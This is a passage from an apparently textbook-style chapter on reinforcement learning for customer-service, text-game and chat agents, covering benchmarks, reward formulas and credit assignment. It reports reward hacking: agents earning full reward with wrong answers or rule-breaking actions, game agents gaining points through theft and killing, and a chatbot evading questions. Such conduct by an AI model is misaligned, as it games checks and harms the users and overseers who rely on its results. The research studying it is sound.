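### Simulated customers and a final database

Large language models made it possible to simulate customers who write freely. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses one to test customer-service agents, language models that can look up and change records as well as talk. In one task, the simulated customer has instructions to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent sees the shop's rules but not the customer's instructions.

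The reward is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1. The first compares the final database with the only correct one, in which the bottle is marked for return and nothing else has changed. The second searches the agent's messages for the required information, here "54.04" and "41.64". As with NJFun, the experimenters wrote the goal, and the agent can hold the conversation in any way that reaches it.

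Others soon turned the test into a training ground. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, trained agents on its 165 tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the customer. For each task the agent held eight conversations, and the training method compared each reward with the average of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage has the same role as (r − b) in REINFORCE. If two of the eight conversations succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all fail, the agent learns nothing from that task.

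Zhao and colleagues removed the check on what the agent tells the customer because it interfered with learning to use the tools. An agent could then return the bottle, quote the wrong savings and still earn full reward. On any task where the correct outcome is to leave the database unchanged, an agent that does nothing earns a reward of 1.

Their largest model, with 32 billion parameters, improved from 50.2% to 67.3% on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a revised version of the test. Those tasks resemble the training tasks. In telecom support, which the RL training did not include, success rose only from 24.8% to 28.3%.

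A single 0 or 1 at the end is a sparse reward, but a database also lets researchers measure partial progress. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) counted the rows that differ between the current database and the correct one. If four rows differ at the start and an action corrects one of them, progress rises from 0 to 0.25 and the action earns 0.25. An action earns a negative amount if it damages a correct row or if the database rejects it for breaking a rule. In training, the researchers used only the negative amounts to adjust individual turns, so that agents would not settle for partial solutions.

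The 32-billion-parameter model scored 79.5% on τ²-bench, compared with 40.7% before any of this training. Training it to imitate 20,000 conversations that had passed the database check brought it to 77.5% without RL, so RL accounts for only part of the gain. With an 8-billion-parameter model, imitation alone scored slightly higher than RL, at 72.1% to 71.8%. The same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the customer in both training and the test, so some of the RL agents' success may also come from familiarity with that customer.

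### How far simulated customers resemble people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models, all playing the customer in the 165 original tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative. They gave all their information at the start and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas people were more likely to object. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated customers than with people. The people were acting out assigned tasks, so customers with problems of their own might differ even more from the simulated ones.

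*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one possible remedy, a more difficult simulated customer, by deleting each sentence of the customer's replies with a probability of 0.4. These incomplete replies lowered the success rate of an agent trained with the ordinary customer from 53.9% to 41.2% on retail tasks. The untrained model's rate fell further, from 46.7% to 32.0%, so training had not made the agent more fragile. But an agent trained with incomplete replies handled them no better than the one trained with the ordinary customer, succeeding on 39.2% of tasks. On a second set of tasks, telling agents that replies might be incomplete made them ask for missing details five times as often, with almost no effect on success.

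Bao and colleagues got better results when the agent wrote down, before each action, what the task required and what was still missing. These notes let them compare the agent's actions in similar situations across several conversations during training, rather than give every turn of a conversation the same credit. In the second set of tasks, this raised a small model's success with incomplete replies from 72.0% to 76.8%. The gain is uncertain because three runs of the same configuration elsewhere in the study differed by up to 6.1 points.

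They also looked for direct signs that agents adapt to one simulator. After four passes through the training data, agents did better with the simulator they had practised on, by 3.9 points for one simulator and 8.8 for the other. After eight passes the order had reversed. Agents may therefore adapt to a simulator, but this comparison gives no stable estimate of how much.

### What a correct database can hide

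The final state of the database shows what the agent changed but not how. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can break the shop's rules by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm, and still receive full reward. Designers can add a check for each rule they think of. *SENTINEL* (2026), for instance, subtracts 0.5 from the reward if the agent changes a record before verifying the customer's identity.

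*UserProxyBench* (2026) reports that the simulated customer broke its own instructions in nearly a quarter of successful conversations. If the customer reveals information too early, the agent earns the reward for an easier task than the designer intended. Errors in the answer key can instead give a good conversation zero reward. *J-tau* (2026) reports that the revised benchmark still contains tasks that no agent can solve and tasks with more than one valid result.

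After each conversation, participants in Zhou and colleagues' study rated aspects of the experience, including efficiency, the effort of answering questions and whether they would use the agent again. The database reward was largely unrelated to these ratings. Similarly, NJFun's callers completed more tasks but did not report a better experience. Su and colleagues acknowledged that a reward based mainly on task success might be too simple for commercial services.

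## Text adventure games with the score as reward

A text adventure game describes a scene in words, and the player types commands such as "go east". These games suit RL because the game program can award points for progress, so nobody has to survey callers or write an answer key. In *Language Understanding for Text-based Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Narasimhan, Kulkarni and Barzilay trained an agent on two such games. The agent knew no English at the start and learned only from its rewards. Later researchers turned to harder games. A good score in these games proved to be weak evidence that an agent understood the text, and the games gave some of their points for theft and killing.

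### From a room description to a command

The game records the player's exact location and health, but the agent receives only text, and one room can have up to 100 descriptions. Narasimhan and colleagues built a neural network with two parts. The first, a *long short-term memory* network (LSTM), processes the description word by word and produces a list of numbers after each word. The average of these lists is a summary of the text, which the second part uses to estimate a value for each verb and each object.

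The value of a command is the average of the two estimates:

Q(s, eat apple) = [Q(s, eat) + Q(s, apple)] / 2

The larger game had 6 verbs and 37 objects, which make 222 commands but need only 43 estimates, one per word. But averaging the estimates for a verb and an object ignores how well they go together. Suppose "eat apple" and "open door" are each worth 0.8 in the kitchen, while "eat door" and "open apple" are worth nothing. The good commands contain the same four words as the bad ones, so their estimates must add up to the same total. If the network values the good commands correctly, at least one of the bad ones gets 0.8 or more. This matters less when only one command is good, because the agent then only has to rank the right verb and the right object first.

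The agent learned by Q-learning, using the network instead of a table to estimate the value of each action. It stored its last 100,000 steps and trained on random samples of them, drawing a quarter of each sample from steps that had earned a positive reward. These steps were rare, and replaying them more often helped the agent reach the best policy about 50 rounds of training sooner than it did with uniform sampling.

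### A house and a ruined castle

Narasimhan and colleagues wrote the first game, Home world, themselves. It has four rooms, and each episode gives the player one of four needs, such as food or sleep. They worded the quests to be confusing. For example, "Not you are sleepy now but you are hungry now" means the player should go to the kitchen and eat the apple. The second game, Fantasy world, came with an open-source game engine and has a vocabulary of 1,340 words, compared with 84 in Home world. Its test quest was to cross a broken bridge, which takes at least five steps, and the player has a 5% chance of falling while on the bridge. They left out a second quest, to find a hidden tomb, because it required more memory and planning than the agent had.

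In their supplement, Narasimhan and colleagues list the rewards:

| Event | Home world | Fantasy world |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the quest | +1 | +5 for the bridge |
| Each step | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Invalid command | −0.1 | −1 |
| Falling off the bridge | – | −0.5 |

They added the step cost themselves, to encourage short solutions. Even in a game, then, the reward was partly the researchers' own design.

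They compared the LSTM with agents that used simpler summaries of the text. One agent only counted words, and another counted pairs of neighbouring words:

| Agent | Home world quests completed | Fantasy world quests completed | Fantasy world average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random commands | about 10% | 5% | Not stated |
| Word counts | 46% | 82% | −12.68 |
| Word-pair counts | 48% | 97% | −26.68 |
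| LSTM | 100% | 96% | −11.33 |

Swapping "sleepy" and "hungry" in the quest above leaves the same words and the same pairs of neighbouring words. The two counting agents therefore can't distinguish the two versions, which probably explains why they completed only about half of the quests. The LSTM can distinguish them because it reads the words in order.

In Fantasy world, the word-pair agent crossed the bridge slightly more often than the LSTM but earned about 15 points less per episode. Step penalties could total at most 2.5 points in a 250-step episode, so most of the lost points must have come from falls and invalid commands.

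### Scoring each command on offer

A network with a fixed list of verbs and objects is no use in games that offer whole sentences as choices. He, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*, used one network to turn the description into a list of numbers and another to turn each available command into a list of the same length. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the command's value:

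Q(s, a) = h₁(s)h₁(a) + h₂(s)h₂(a) + …

If the description becomes (0.5, −2), a command with the list (1, −3) scores 0.5 + 6 = 6.5, and one with the list (1, 2) scores 0.5 − 4 = −3.5. The agent can score any number of commands this way, including ones it has never seen.

He and colleagues tested this agent, the *deep reinforcement relevance network* (DRRN), on two games, one with up to four choices at a time and the other with up to nine. They assigned a reward to every ending by hand. In the larger game, Machine of Death, an ending in which the character is shot was worth −20, and the best ending, in which he overcomes his fear, was worth 30. Rewards like these reflect judgments that are easy to miss. For example, *Using reinforcement learning to learn how to play text-based games* (2018) sets the rewards for a courtroom game at −30 for death and −1 for every 100 years in prison. The longest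 sentence, 2,000 years, has a reward of −20, so the agent should choose it over death.

On Machine of Death, the DRRN scored an average of 11.2, compared with 5.2 for the best rival network and about −8 for random choice. Eight human players averaged −5.5 on their first attempts and 16.0 once they had experience. The researchers then had two people reword nearly all the commands. The trained agent still scored 10.5, so it had not merely memorized the commands' exact wording.

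### Letting a language model propose commands

In games where the player types freely, the agent has no list of possible commands to score. The 1980 game Zork I recognizes 697 words, which make more than 200 billion four-word commands. Nearly all are nonsense, such as "eat troll with egg". Jericho, a collection of text games written for human players, helps agents by listing the *admissible* commands, which the game recognizes and which change its state. It finds them by trying combinations of verbs and objects in the game and restoring the earlier state after each attempt, which a player in an ordinary game can't do.

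*Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020) replaced this help with a language model called CALM. CALM is GPT-2 trained on records of people playing 590 text games, excluding the games used for testing. It reads the latest description, the previous one and the command in between, then proposes 30 commands. A DRRN chooses among them and learns from the score, while CALM stays fixed so that it doesn't adapt to one game.

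On 28 Jericho games, the average scores as a share of the maximum were:

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random choice among CALM's commands | 1.8% |
| Hand-written rules | 5.6% |
| DRRN choosing among CALM's commands | 9.4% |
| DRRN choosing among admissible commands | 13.0% |

CALM did not match Jericho's list on average, but on 8 of the 28 games it beat both the DRRN and another agent that relied on the list. Yao and colleagues suggest that this is because CALM leaves out legal but pointless commands that people never type. Proposing commands was only part of the difficulty, since the agent would have averaged 14.7% if it had reliably repeated its best training score on each game. *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games* (2023) reports that a much lighter agent did better on average across 10 Jericho games than agents that used language models, so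 knowledge of how people play may not be essential for a good score.

### High scores from meaningless text

Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, tested whether the DRRN needed the meaning of the text. They trained it on 12 Jericho games, with the list of admissible commands, and removed meaning in two ways. One version received only the name of the current location and the text of the commands. The other received a fixed random list of numbers in place of each description and command, so changing a single word produced an unrelated list.

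| What the agent received | Average final score |
|---|---|
| Full text | 21% |
| Location name and readable commands | 12% |
| Random numbers for every text | 25% |

The agent without language scored lower than the normal agent on only one game, Zork I (35.5 against 39.4), and nearly doubled the normal agent's score on another. As the poor result for location names shows, the agent needed to tell situations apart, and a random code does this as well as a sentence. It played the same game thousands of times, and the same commands mostly had the same results, so it could learn which codes led to points.

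Repeating the same random events in every episode does not fully explain the result. When Yao and colleagues varied those events between episodes, the full-text and random-code agents both averaged about 17%.

Yao and colleagues also trained a version to work out which command came between two successive descriptions, which forces the network to retain information about the game from the text. This version averaged 23%, but its advantage was clearer in a new game. After training it on Zork I, they kept its reading network and retrained the rest on Zork III for 10,000 steps. It scored about 1 point out of 7, while agents trained on Zork III from scratch scored around 0.4 after 100,000 steps. The normal agent's reading network transferred worse than random codes.

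These results weaken the evidence from Home world. With four rooms, at most three descriptions per room and twelve ways to state the quest, the agent could meet at most 4 × 3 × 12 = 144 combinations, few enough to memorize. Narasimhan and colleagues found that the trained LSTM helped an agent learn a rearranged house almost 20 rounds sooner, but the new house used the same descriptions. The test with reworded commands by He and colleagues is stronger evidence of some sensitivity to meaning, though the situations in the game were unchanged.

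Another check is to test agents on games they have never played. Adolphs and Hofmann (2019) did this with *LeDeepChef* in a Microsoft competition where the player finds a recipe, collects the ingredients and cooks a meal. The recipe and the house change from game to game, so memorized codes would be little help. A recipe may call for a fried pepper when the pepper on the counter is already fried, and frying it again burns it and loses the game. Their agent came second. They had trained part of it on labelled recipes, rather than on the score, to work out which steps remained, and this left it with far fewer commands to choose from.

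### Points for harm

Game authors award points for solving puzzles, not for good behaviour, so an agent that understands the text perfectly may still do things its designers would not want. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) measured this in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, using 25 games from Infocom, the maker of Zork. Students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and labelling every morally significant event. Each label records whether the action is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder scores 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. An action counts as bad if it has a bad aspect, even if the circumstances might justify it.

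When human experts played for the maximum score, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral by these labels. In one game, the player earns points for killing a lizard in a gruesome way but none for helping an old man. The labels involve judgment, but crowdworkers in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022) largely agreed about where moral questions arose, finding 81% of 210 labelled situations morally significant.

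Hendrycks and colleagues trained CALM agents on the games' points and kept the labels for evaluation, apart from experiments with an ideal judge. They measured harm by adding up the seriousness of all the actions in an episode that harmed others:

| Agent | Harm per episode | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among CALM's commands | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| CALM trained on points | 3.13 | 3.68% |
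| The same, avoiding commands that a model flags | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| The same, avoiding commands that the labels flag | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

Training on points raised harm by about 14% over random choice and progress about fourfold. The third agent used a language model trained on everyday moral judgments. If the model flagged a command, the agent subtracted 10 from the command's value, which in effect banned it. This cut harm by 39% with almost no loss of points. (Hendrycks and colleagues give 64% in their text, but their table doesn't support that figure.)

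They also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward after each harmful action. With perfect labels, this reduced harm only to 1.26, compared with 0.13 for the ban. The agent has to commit a harmful act before it can learn about the penalty, and the points for the act may outweigh it. However, a penalty can be based on what the action did, while their model used only the wording of the command.

Good conduct had little effect on these agents' scores, but it may lower a better player's score more. The agents earned less than 4% of the points, and an agent that rarely gets past the opening puzzles seldom reaches a point where it must commit murder to continue. The experts' routes contained few unnecessary immoral actions and still had a harm score of 14.12, so a full score appears to require a good deal of harm.

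MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues released in 2023, consists of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than half a million scenes in total. The player picks from a short list of options. A language model labelled the scenes for ethical violations, harm to people's wellbeing and the pursuit of power. Pan and colleagues compared each agent's conduct with a random player's. A DRRN trained to collect the games' achievements scored more points than the random player but behaved worse on all three measures. Instructing language-model agents to act morally, or penalizing harmful choices, improved conduct but usually lowered the score somewhat.

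### Language models in houses and shops

By 2025, researchers were applying RL to language models that could already read and follow instructions. Two common training environments are ALFWorld, a text version of household tasks such as heating or cleaning an object and putting it away, and WebShop, a simulated shop in which the agent must find and buy a product that fits a request. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop, and subtracts 0.1 for an invalid action, the same penalty as in Home world.

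These agents often get a list of commands as well. The ALFWorld instructions in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) include every admissible action at each step. An agent that already knows English is less likely to treat the text as arbitrary codes, but it could still memorize its training tasks. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) therefore tests agents in rooms they haven't seen and adds a version of WebShop with no test requests from training.

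### Which step earned the reward

In ALFWorld, the agent usually receives a reward only when it finishes the task. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) points out that success often depends on a few critical actions among many preparatory or redundant ones. Working out which actions led to the reward is the *credit assignment* problem.

The usual starting point is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task and which Zhao and colleagues used for customer-service agents. *SHARPO* (2026) notes that GRPO gives every word in a run the same advantage, so useless actions in a successful run also become more likely, as they do with REINFORCE.

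GiGPO, a method from 2025, looks for moments when several runs reached the same state and then compares what each did next. Suppose three runs reach the sink with a dirty mug in hand, and finishing the task earns 1. With the discount factor of 0.95 that *AdaStep* (2026) uses for GiGPO:

| Action at the sink | Result | Discounted return | Difference from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the mug | Reward arrives 2 steps later | 0.90 | +0.40 |
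| Opens a drawer | Reward arrives 10 steps later | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Leaves the kitchen | Fails | 0 | −0.50 |

GiGPO adds these differences, or a rescaled version of them, to the advantage for the whole run. Cleaning the mug therefore gets more credit than opening the drawer, even though both runs succeeded. In reported tests, GiGPO's success rate was more than 12 percentage points higher than GRPO's on ALFWorld and more than 9 points higher on WebShop.

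The comparison is only possible when runs pass through the same state, and two states that look alike may differ in what happened earlier. For example, an agent at the sink may or may not have already found the mug's cupboard. A later method, HGPO, also uses the history to group states, as *AdaStep* explains. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* instead gets step credit from a separate model, which the training program must call for every update. If that model becomes unavailable, training waits and then stops.

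Small differences between these methods are hard to interpret. *SHARPO*, for example, measures success on 128 tasks. If an agent's true success rate were 80%, random task selection alone would give its measured rate a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points.

### How training collapses

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so it can magnify small differences between runs. Suppose eight runs all fail and one of them is penalized 0.1 for an invalid command. The mean reward is −0.0125 and the standard deviation is about 0.033, so the run with the invalid command gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38. A trivial mistake produces as large an update as a single success among eight runs would, and the other seven failures become more likely because they had no invalid commands.

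Wang and colleagues studied such breakdowns in 2025 with RAGEN, a system for training language-model agents on small tasks such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Success often rose at first and then collapsed. The agents began to repeat a few stock lines of reasoning, their rewards within each group became nearly identical, and the updates to the network suddenly grew very large. Wang and colleagues called this the "echo trap". Their remedies included training only on the starting positions with the most varied results, which are mostly puzzles that the agent solves some of the time. This kept training stable for longer.

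## Open-ended chat with a hand-written reward

Casual conversation has no task to complete or score to earn, so a chatbot's designer has to decide what makes a conversation good. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li and colleagues defined a formula that rewarded replies for being easy to answer, adding something new and fitting what came before. A program could compute all three from the text alone, so training needed no human callers, ratings or reference answers.

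### Three formulas

To measure ease of answering, Li and colleagues listed eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and calculated how likely each was to come next:

r₁ = −(1/8) Σ (1/Nₛ) log p(s | a)

Here a is the chatbot's reply, s is one of the eight dull replies and Nₛ is the number of words in s. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so the minus sign makes r₁ large when dull replies are unlikely. The probability p comes from the original supervised model, not the policy being trained, so the chatbot can't raise r₁ just by dropping the eight phrases from its replies. Many other dull replies are possible, but Li and colleagues expected the network to represent similar phrases in similar ways, so that avoiding some would mean avoiding others.

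The second formula, for information flow, penalizes a speaker for repeating itself:

r₂ = −log cos(h₁, h₂)

The network encodes the speaker's previous turn as a list of numbers h₁ and its new turn as h₂. The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and falls towards 0 as they diverge. A cosine of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.11, a cosine of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a cosine of 0.01 gives 4.6. The formula is undefined if the cosine is zero or negative, so a program needs an extra rule for those cases. The reward grows without limit as the cosine approaches zero, which favours an abrupt change of subject over a remark that develops the current one.

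Coherence works against this:

r₃ = (1/Nₐ) log p(a | p, q) + (1/N_q) log p_back(q | a)

The first term measures how likely the reply is after the last two turns, p and q. The second uses a model trained in the opposite direction to measure how likely the previous turn, q, is given the reply. "I don't know" scores high on the first term but low on the second, because it could follow almost anything. The sum measures *mutual information*, or how much knowing either the reply or the previous turn helps predict the other. Li and colleagues included this measure because ungrammatical or irrelevant replies might otherwise earn high rewards.

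The total is r = 0.25r₁ + 0.25r₂ + 0.5r₃.

Suppose a user asks "How old are you?" and the chatbot answers "Twenty-five. Why do you ask?" In this invented example, the dull replies have an average log-probability of −3 per word, so r₁ = 3. The cosine with the chatbot's previous turn is 0.5, so r₂ is about 0.69. The two coherence terms are −1.5 and −2, so r₃ = −3.5. The reward is

0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 0.69 + 0.5 × (−3.5) ≈ −0.83.

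If the chatbot says "I don't know" instead, another dull reply is likely to follow, so r₁ might be only 1. With the same r₂ and an r₃ of −4, the reward is about −1.58. Both rewards are negative, but training still favours the specific answer because the policy gradient depends on how the rewards compare with the baseline. Two thirds of the difference between them comes from r₁, which is higher for the specific answer because it ends with a question.

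### Two copies in conversation

The supervised model was trained on about 80 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. RL starting from that model would have trained mostly on dull replies, so Li and colleagues first trained the model with a policy gradient whose only reward was the mutual-information score. This step needed RL because the backward probability can be computed only once the reply is complete.

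Two copies of the resulting model then talked to each other. For opening lines, Li and colleagues took 10 million subtitle messages and kept the 800,000 least likely to draw the reply "I don't know what you are talking about". The conversations lasted two turns at first and later up to five. They were kept short because the program generated five candidate replies at each turn, so following every candidate for five turns would give 5⁵ = 3,125 conversations from a single opening line.

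The update multiplied the gradient for each reply by the total reward of the conversation, so a reply got credit if it led to good later turns. After RL, the conversation that had got stuck on "See you later" lasted longer. One copy said it was going to the police station. The other offered to come along, was refused and asked why. The conversation reached seven turns before one copy said "I don't know what you are talking about".

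### Longer conversations, similar replies

Li and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 opening lines, again with copies talking to each other. Conversations averaged 2.68 turns with the supervised model, 3.40 with the mutual-information model and 4.48 after RL. The program stopped counting turns when a copy used one of eight listed dull phrases, or when two consecutive turns by the same copy shared more than 80% of their words. The reward had already penalized dull replies and repetition in much the same way, so conversation length is not an independent test of whether RL made the dialogue livelier.

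Human judges provide better evidence. They compared the RL model with the mutual-information model in three ways:

| What judges compared | RL better | RL worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a single reply | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which reply was easier to answer | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Quality of a five-turn conversation | 72% | 12% | 16% |

Li and colleagues expected little change in single replies because they trained the model for reward over a whole conversation. The large gap in the last row supports their claim that a reply's effect on later turns matters. But the judges read conversations between two copies of a model, and nobody in the experiment talked to the chatbot. A person might have steered it into situations that the copies never reached.

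The model also tended to end its replies with a question. This often helped, as when it answered a question about its age and then asked why the other speaker wanted to know. But when asked for its full name, it replied only "What's yours?", which is easy to answer and keeps the conversation going but doesn't give the name. None of the three formulas measures whether a reply answers the question.

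### The boy named Daniel

Some conversations repeated in a loop. In one, a copy asked "What's your name?" and the other said "Daniel." The first asked "How old are you?" and the other replied "Twelve. What's your name?" The first said it was Daniel too, the other asked its age, and it replied "Twelve. What's your name?", which started the cycle again.

Each copy gave its name, then gave its age and asked the other's name, then asked the other's age, and then gave its name again. r₂ did not penalize this loop because it compares each turn only with the same copy's previous turn, and those two were never similar. The questions were also easy to answer, so r₁ did not discourage them either. Li and colleagues attributed the loop to the model's two-turn memory, which meant that neither copy could tell it had asked the same question before.

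Comparing each turn with all of the speaker's earlier ones would not have caught this loop in training, because a copy doesn't repeat itself until its fourth turn, and neither copy speaks more than three times in a five-turn training conversation. The length measure would have counted the loop as a long, successful conversation. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a dissertation that covers this work, notes that human conversations usually run to tens or even hundreds of turns.

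Li and colleagues concluded that no hand-written reward could cover everything that makes a conversation good. They wrote that the rewards would ideally come from people. Other researchers pursued this idea by looking for signs that users were enjoying a chat.

### A classifier in place of the formula

In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) tried to avoid defining a good reply. They trained a classifier to tell human replies from machine ones and used its estimated probability that a reply was human as the reward. They kept training the classifier on the chatbot's latest replies, updating it five times for each update of the chatbot. The method is called *adversarial* training because the two models compete. Researchers later used learned rewards instead of hand-written ones for story generation too.

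REINFORCE gives every word in a reply the same credit, so Li and colleagues also tried estimating a separate reward for each word. They took the reply up to that word, had the chatbot finish it in five ways and averaged the classifier's scores. A 20-word reply needs 100 completions, so they spread the work over eight graphics processors. Training the classifier on unfinished replies was faster but made it less accurate.

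Training was also unstable. Even though the chatbot had started from a supervised model, its perplexity rose sharply after a few hours. If the chatbot gets worse for a while, the classifier easily identifies all its replies as machine-made and gives them all low scores. The scores then contain almost no information about which replies are better, and the chatbot is very unlikely to produce a good one by chance. Li and colleagues fixed this by alternating RL updates with supervised training on human replies, so the chatbot still needed imitation to keep its replies good enough for the reward to be useful.

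To test the result, they trained a new classifier as an evaluator and measured how often each model fooled it. A model whose replies were indistinguishable from human ones would score 0.5. The best adversarial model scored 0.098, against 0.049 for a supervised model that always picked the most likely next word. But a supervised model that sampled words according to their probabilities scored 0.372, even though some of its replies were nonsense, such as one that began "objects pick objects up objects".

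Li and colleagues exposed the problem with a second test, in which a classifier had to tell each model's replies from randomly chosen human lines. It was right 95% of the time for the adversarial model but only 68% for random sampling, whose replies evidently had little to do with the conversation. This classifier was similar in structure to the one used for the reward, so a high reward may mean that a reply is convincing, or only that the reward classifier is weak.

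Judges again compared the chatbot with the mutual-information model. They preferred the chatbot's single replies 62% to 18%, a much clearer win than the formula had produced, and its three-turn conversations 72% to 10%. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that the classifier was a more general reward. But they still used hand-written rules, dropping short replies from the training data, giving less weight to dull ones and penalizing repeated words in the chatbot's output. They applied these measures to the standard supervised models too.

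The classifier's input was a reply and the two turns before it, so it could still miss a loop like the one about Daniel. Sounding human also doesn't guarantee good conversation, since people say "I don't know" too. When Li and colleagues tried the method on machine translation, they saw no clear improvement. They suggested that it helps most when many different outputs are acceptable, as in chat.

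### Saying more or listening better

A designer who combines several rewards has to decide how much each one counts. Cai, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning as Conversation*, tested the effect of leaving out one reward. They trained a "teacher" chatbot to pass on the contents of a short text, such as the opening of a news story, through conversation. The teacher practised with a "student" chatbot that could not see the text and did not change during training.

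One reward measured how much of the text P each new remark U added to the conversation so far, H:

coverage = ROUGE-1(P, H + U) − ROUGE-1(P, H)

ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words. If a remark raises it from 0.30 to 0.45, the coverage reward is 0.15. If the teacher repeats an earlier remark, the reward is zero or negative, however long ago the teacher made it. The formula therefore detects repetition that a comparison of consecutive turns would miss.

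The other reward was the output of a coherence classifier. Cai and colleagues trained it on recorded conversations, with the real next reply as a coherent example and later replies from the same conversation as incoherent ones. They also kept some supervised training, because RL alone would have made the teacher's language ungrammatical.

They then recruited 24 people to talk to the different versions. On news stories, the results were:

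| Reward | Word overlap with the story | Classifier's coherence score | Coherence rated by people, 1 to 3 | Missing facts people could fill in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 38.9 | 0.52 | 2.28 | 28.1% |
| Coverage | 81.5 | 0.25 | 2.14 | 58.6% |
| Coherence | 30.5 | 0.85 | 2.40 | 40.2% |
| Both | 65.8 | 0.60 | 2.57 | 52.5% |

For the last column, people tried to restore words removed from sentences in the story, using only their conversation with the teacher.

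When trained on the coverage reward alone, the teacher copied sentences from the text whatever the user said. Asked what Concorde was famous for, it gave the dates when the aircraft first flew and entered service. When trained on coherence alone, it addressed the question but said that Concorde was famous for "the speed of sound at Mach 2.04", when the top speed given in the text was more than twice the speed of sound. The version trained on both rewards answered correctly.

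The classifier gave its highest score to the version trained on coherence alone, but people found the version with both rewards more coherent. Cai and colleagues explain that a teacher rewarded only for coherence rewrites the text so freely that it introduces errors. On abstracts of research papers, the coherence-only version's overall rating fell from 1.40 out of 3 before RL to 1.25, so by that measure the training did harm. The version with both rewards got 2.09. These ratings cover only 16 texts of each kind, and the overall rating deducted points for being uninformative or incoherent, which favours a teacher trained on both rewards.

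### Scoring a reply by what happens next

RLHF usually rewards a language model for one reply at a time, which encourages it to answer at once even when the request is vague. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) returned to the idea of scoring a reply by the turns that follow. Li and colleagues had used a second copy of the chatbot to produce those turns, but *CollabLLM* used GPT-4o-mini to play a user with a definite goal, such as writing a particular article. The simulated user was instructed to start with vague requests and make occasional mistakes.

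For each reply, the program simulated up to two further turns, did this three times and averaged the results of another hand-written formula:

reward = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's rating

How task success is measured depends on the task. For a maths problem, it is whether the answer is correct. The middle term is a penalty for the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. A language model gives the rating, from 0 to 1, based on qualities such as how engaging the conversation is.

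Suppose a user asks for help with a maths problem but leaves out a detail. If the assistant asks about it, two of the three simulated conversations reach the right answer, with an average of 800 tokens and a rating of 0.6. Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.0005 for maths, so the reward is 0.67 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.87. If the assistant guesses instead, all three conversations fail, with 400 tokens and a rating of 0.4, and the reward is 0 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2. A reward for immediate success would be zero for the assistant's question, because the question contains no answer.

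The weights can still give a failed conversation a higher reward than a successful one. A conversation that fails after 800 tokens but has a perfect engagement rating scores 0.6, while one that succeeds after 2,000 tokens with an engagement rating of 0.5 scores 0.5.

Wu and colleagues used this reward to train Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, in several ways. The best version for maths solved 16.5% of the problems in simulated conversations, compared with 11.0% for the original model and 12.5% for the same model when it was told to ask questions. In document editing, the interactivity rating rose from 46 to 92 out of 100. This gain in interactivity is weaker evidence because the reward included a rating for engagement, much as the earlier chat reward included rules against dullness.

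Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write blog posts, stories or personal statements with one of the assistants. They report that people were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained model than with the original and took 10.4% less time. This is stronger evidence than Li and colleagues had in 2016, since real users took part. One participant complained that the assistant asked for information it already had. In a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

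The gains may depend on how the user is simulated. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants with different simulated users and the same reward, a score that two language models gave to the whole conversation. When the simulated user was a model told to role-play, training raised the assistant's score in simulation from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people used the assistants for writing tasks like those in the CollabLLM study, they preferred this trained assistant to the original in only 50.6% of comparisons, no better than chance. They preferred an assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages to the original in 58.1% of comparisons.

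Suh and colleagues' result shows that a reward can rise steeply in simulated conversations while real users notice no improvement. It doesn't contradict the earlier user study, because they did not use the CollabLLM reward. *MIMESIS* (2026) also trains the simulated user before the assistant. That simulator produces thoughts and reactions as well as messages. The method turns them into coaching notes on individual replies, which supplement the reward for completing the task.

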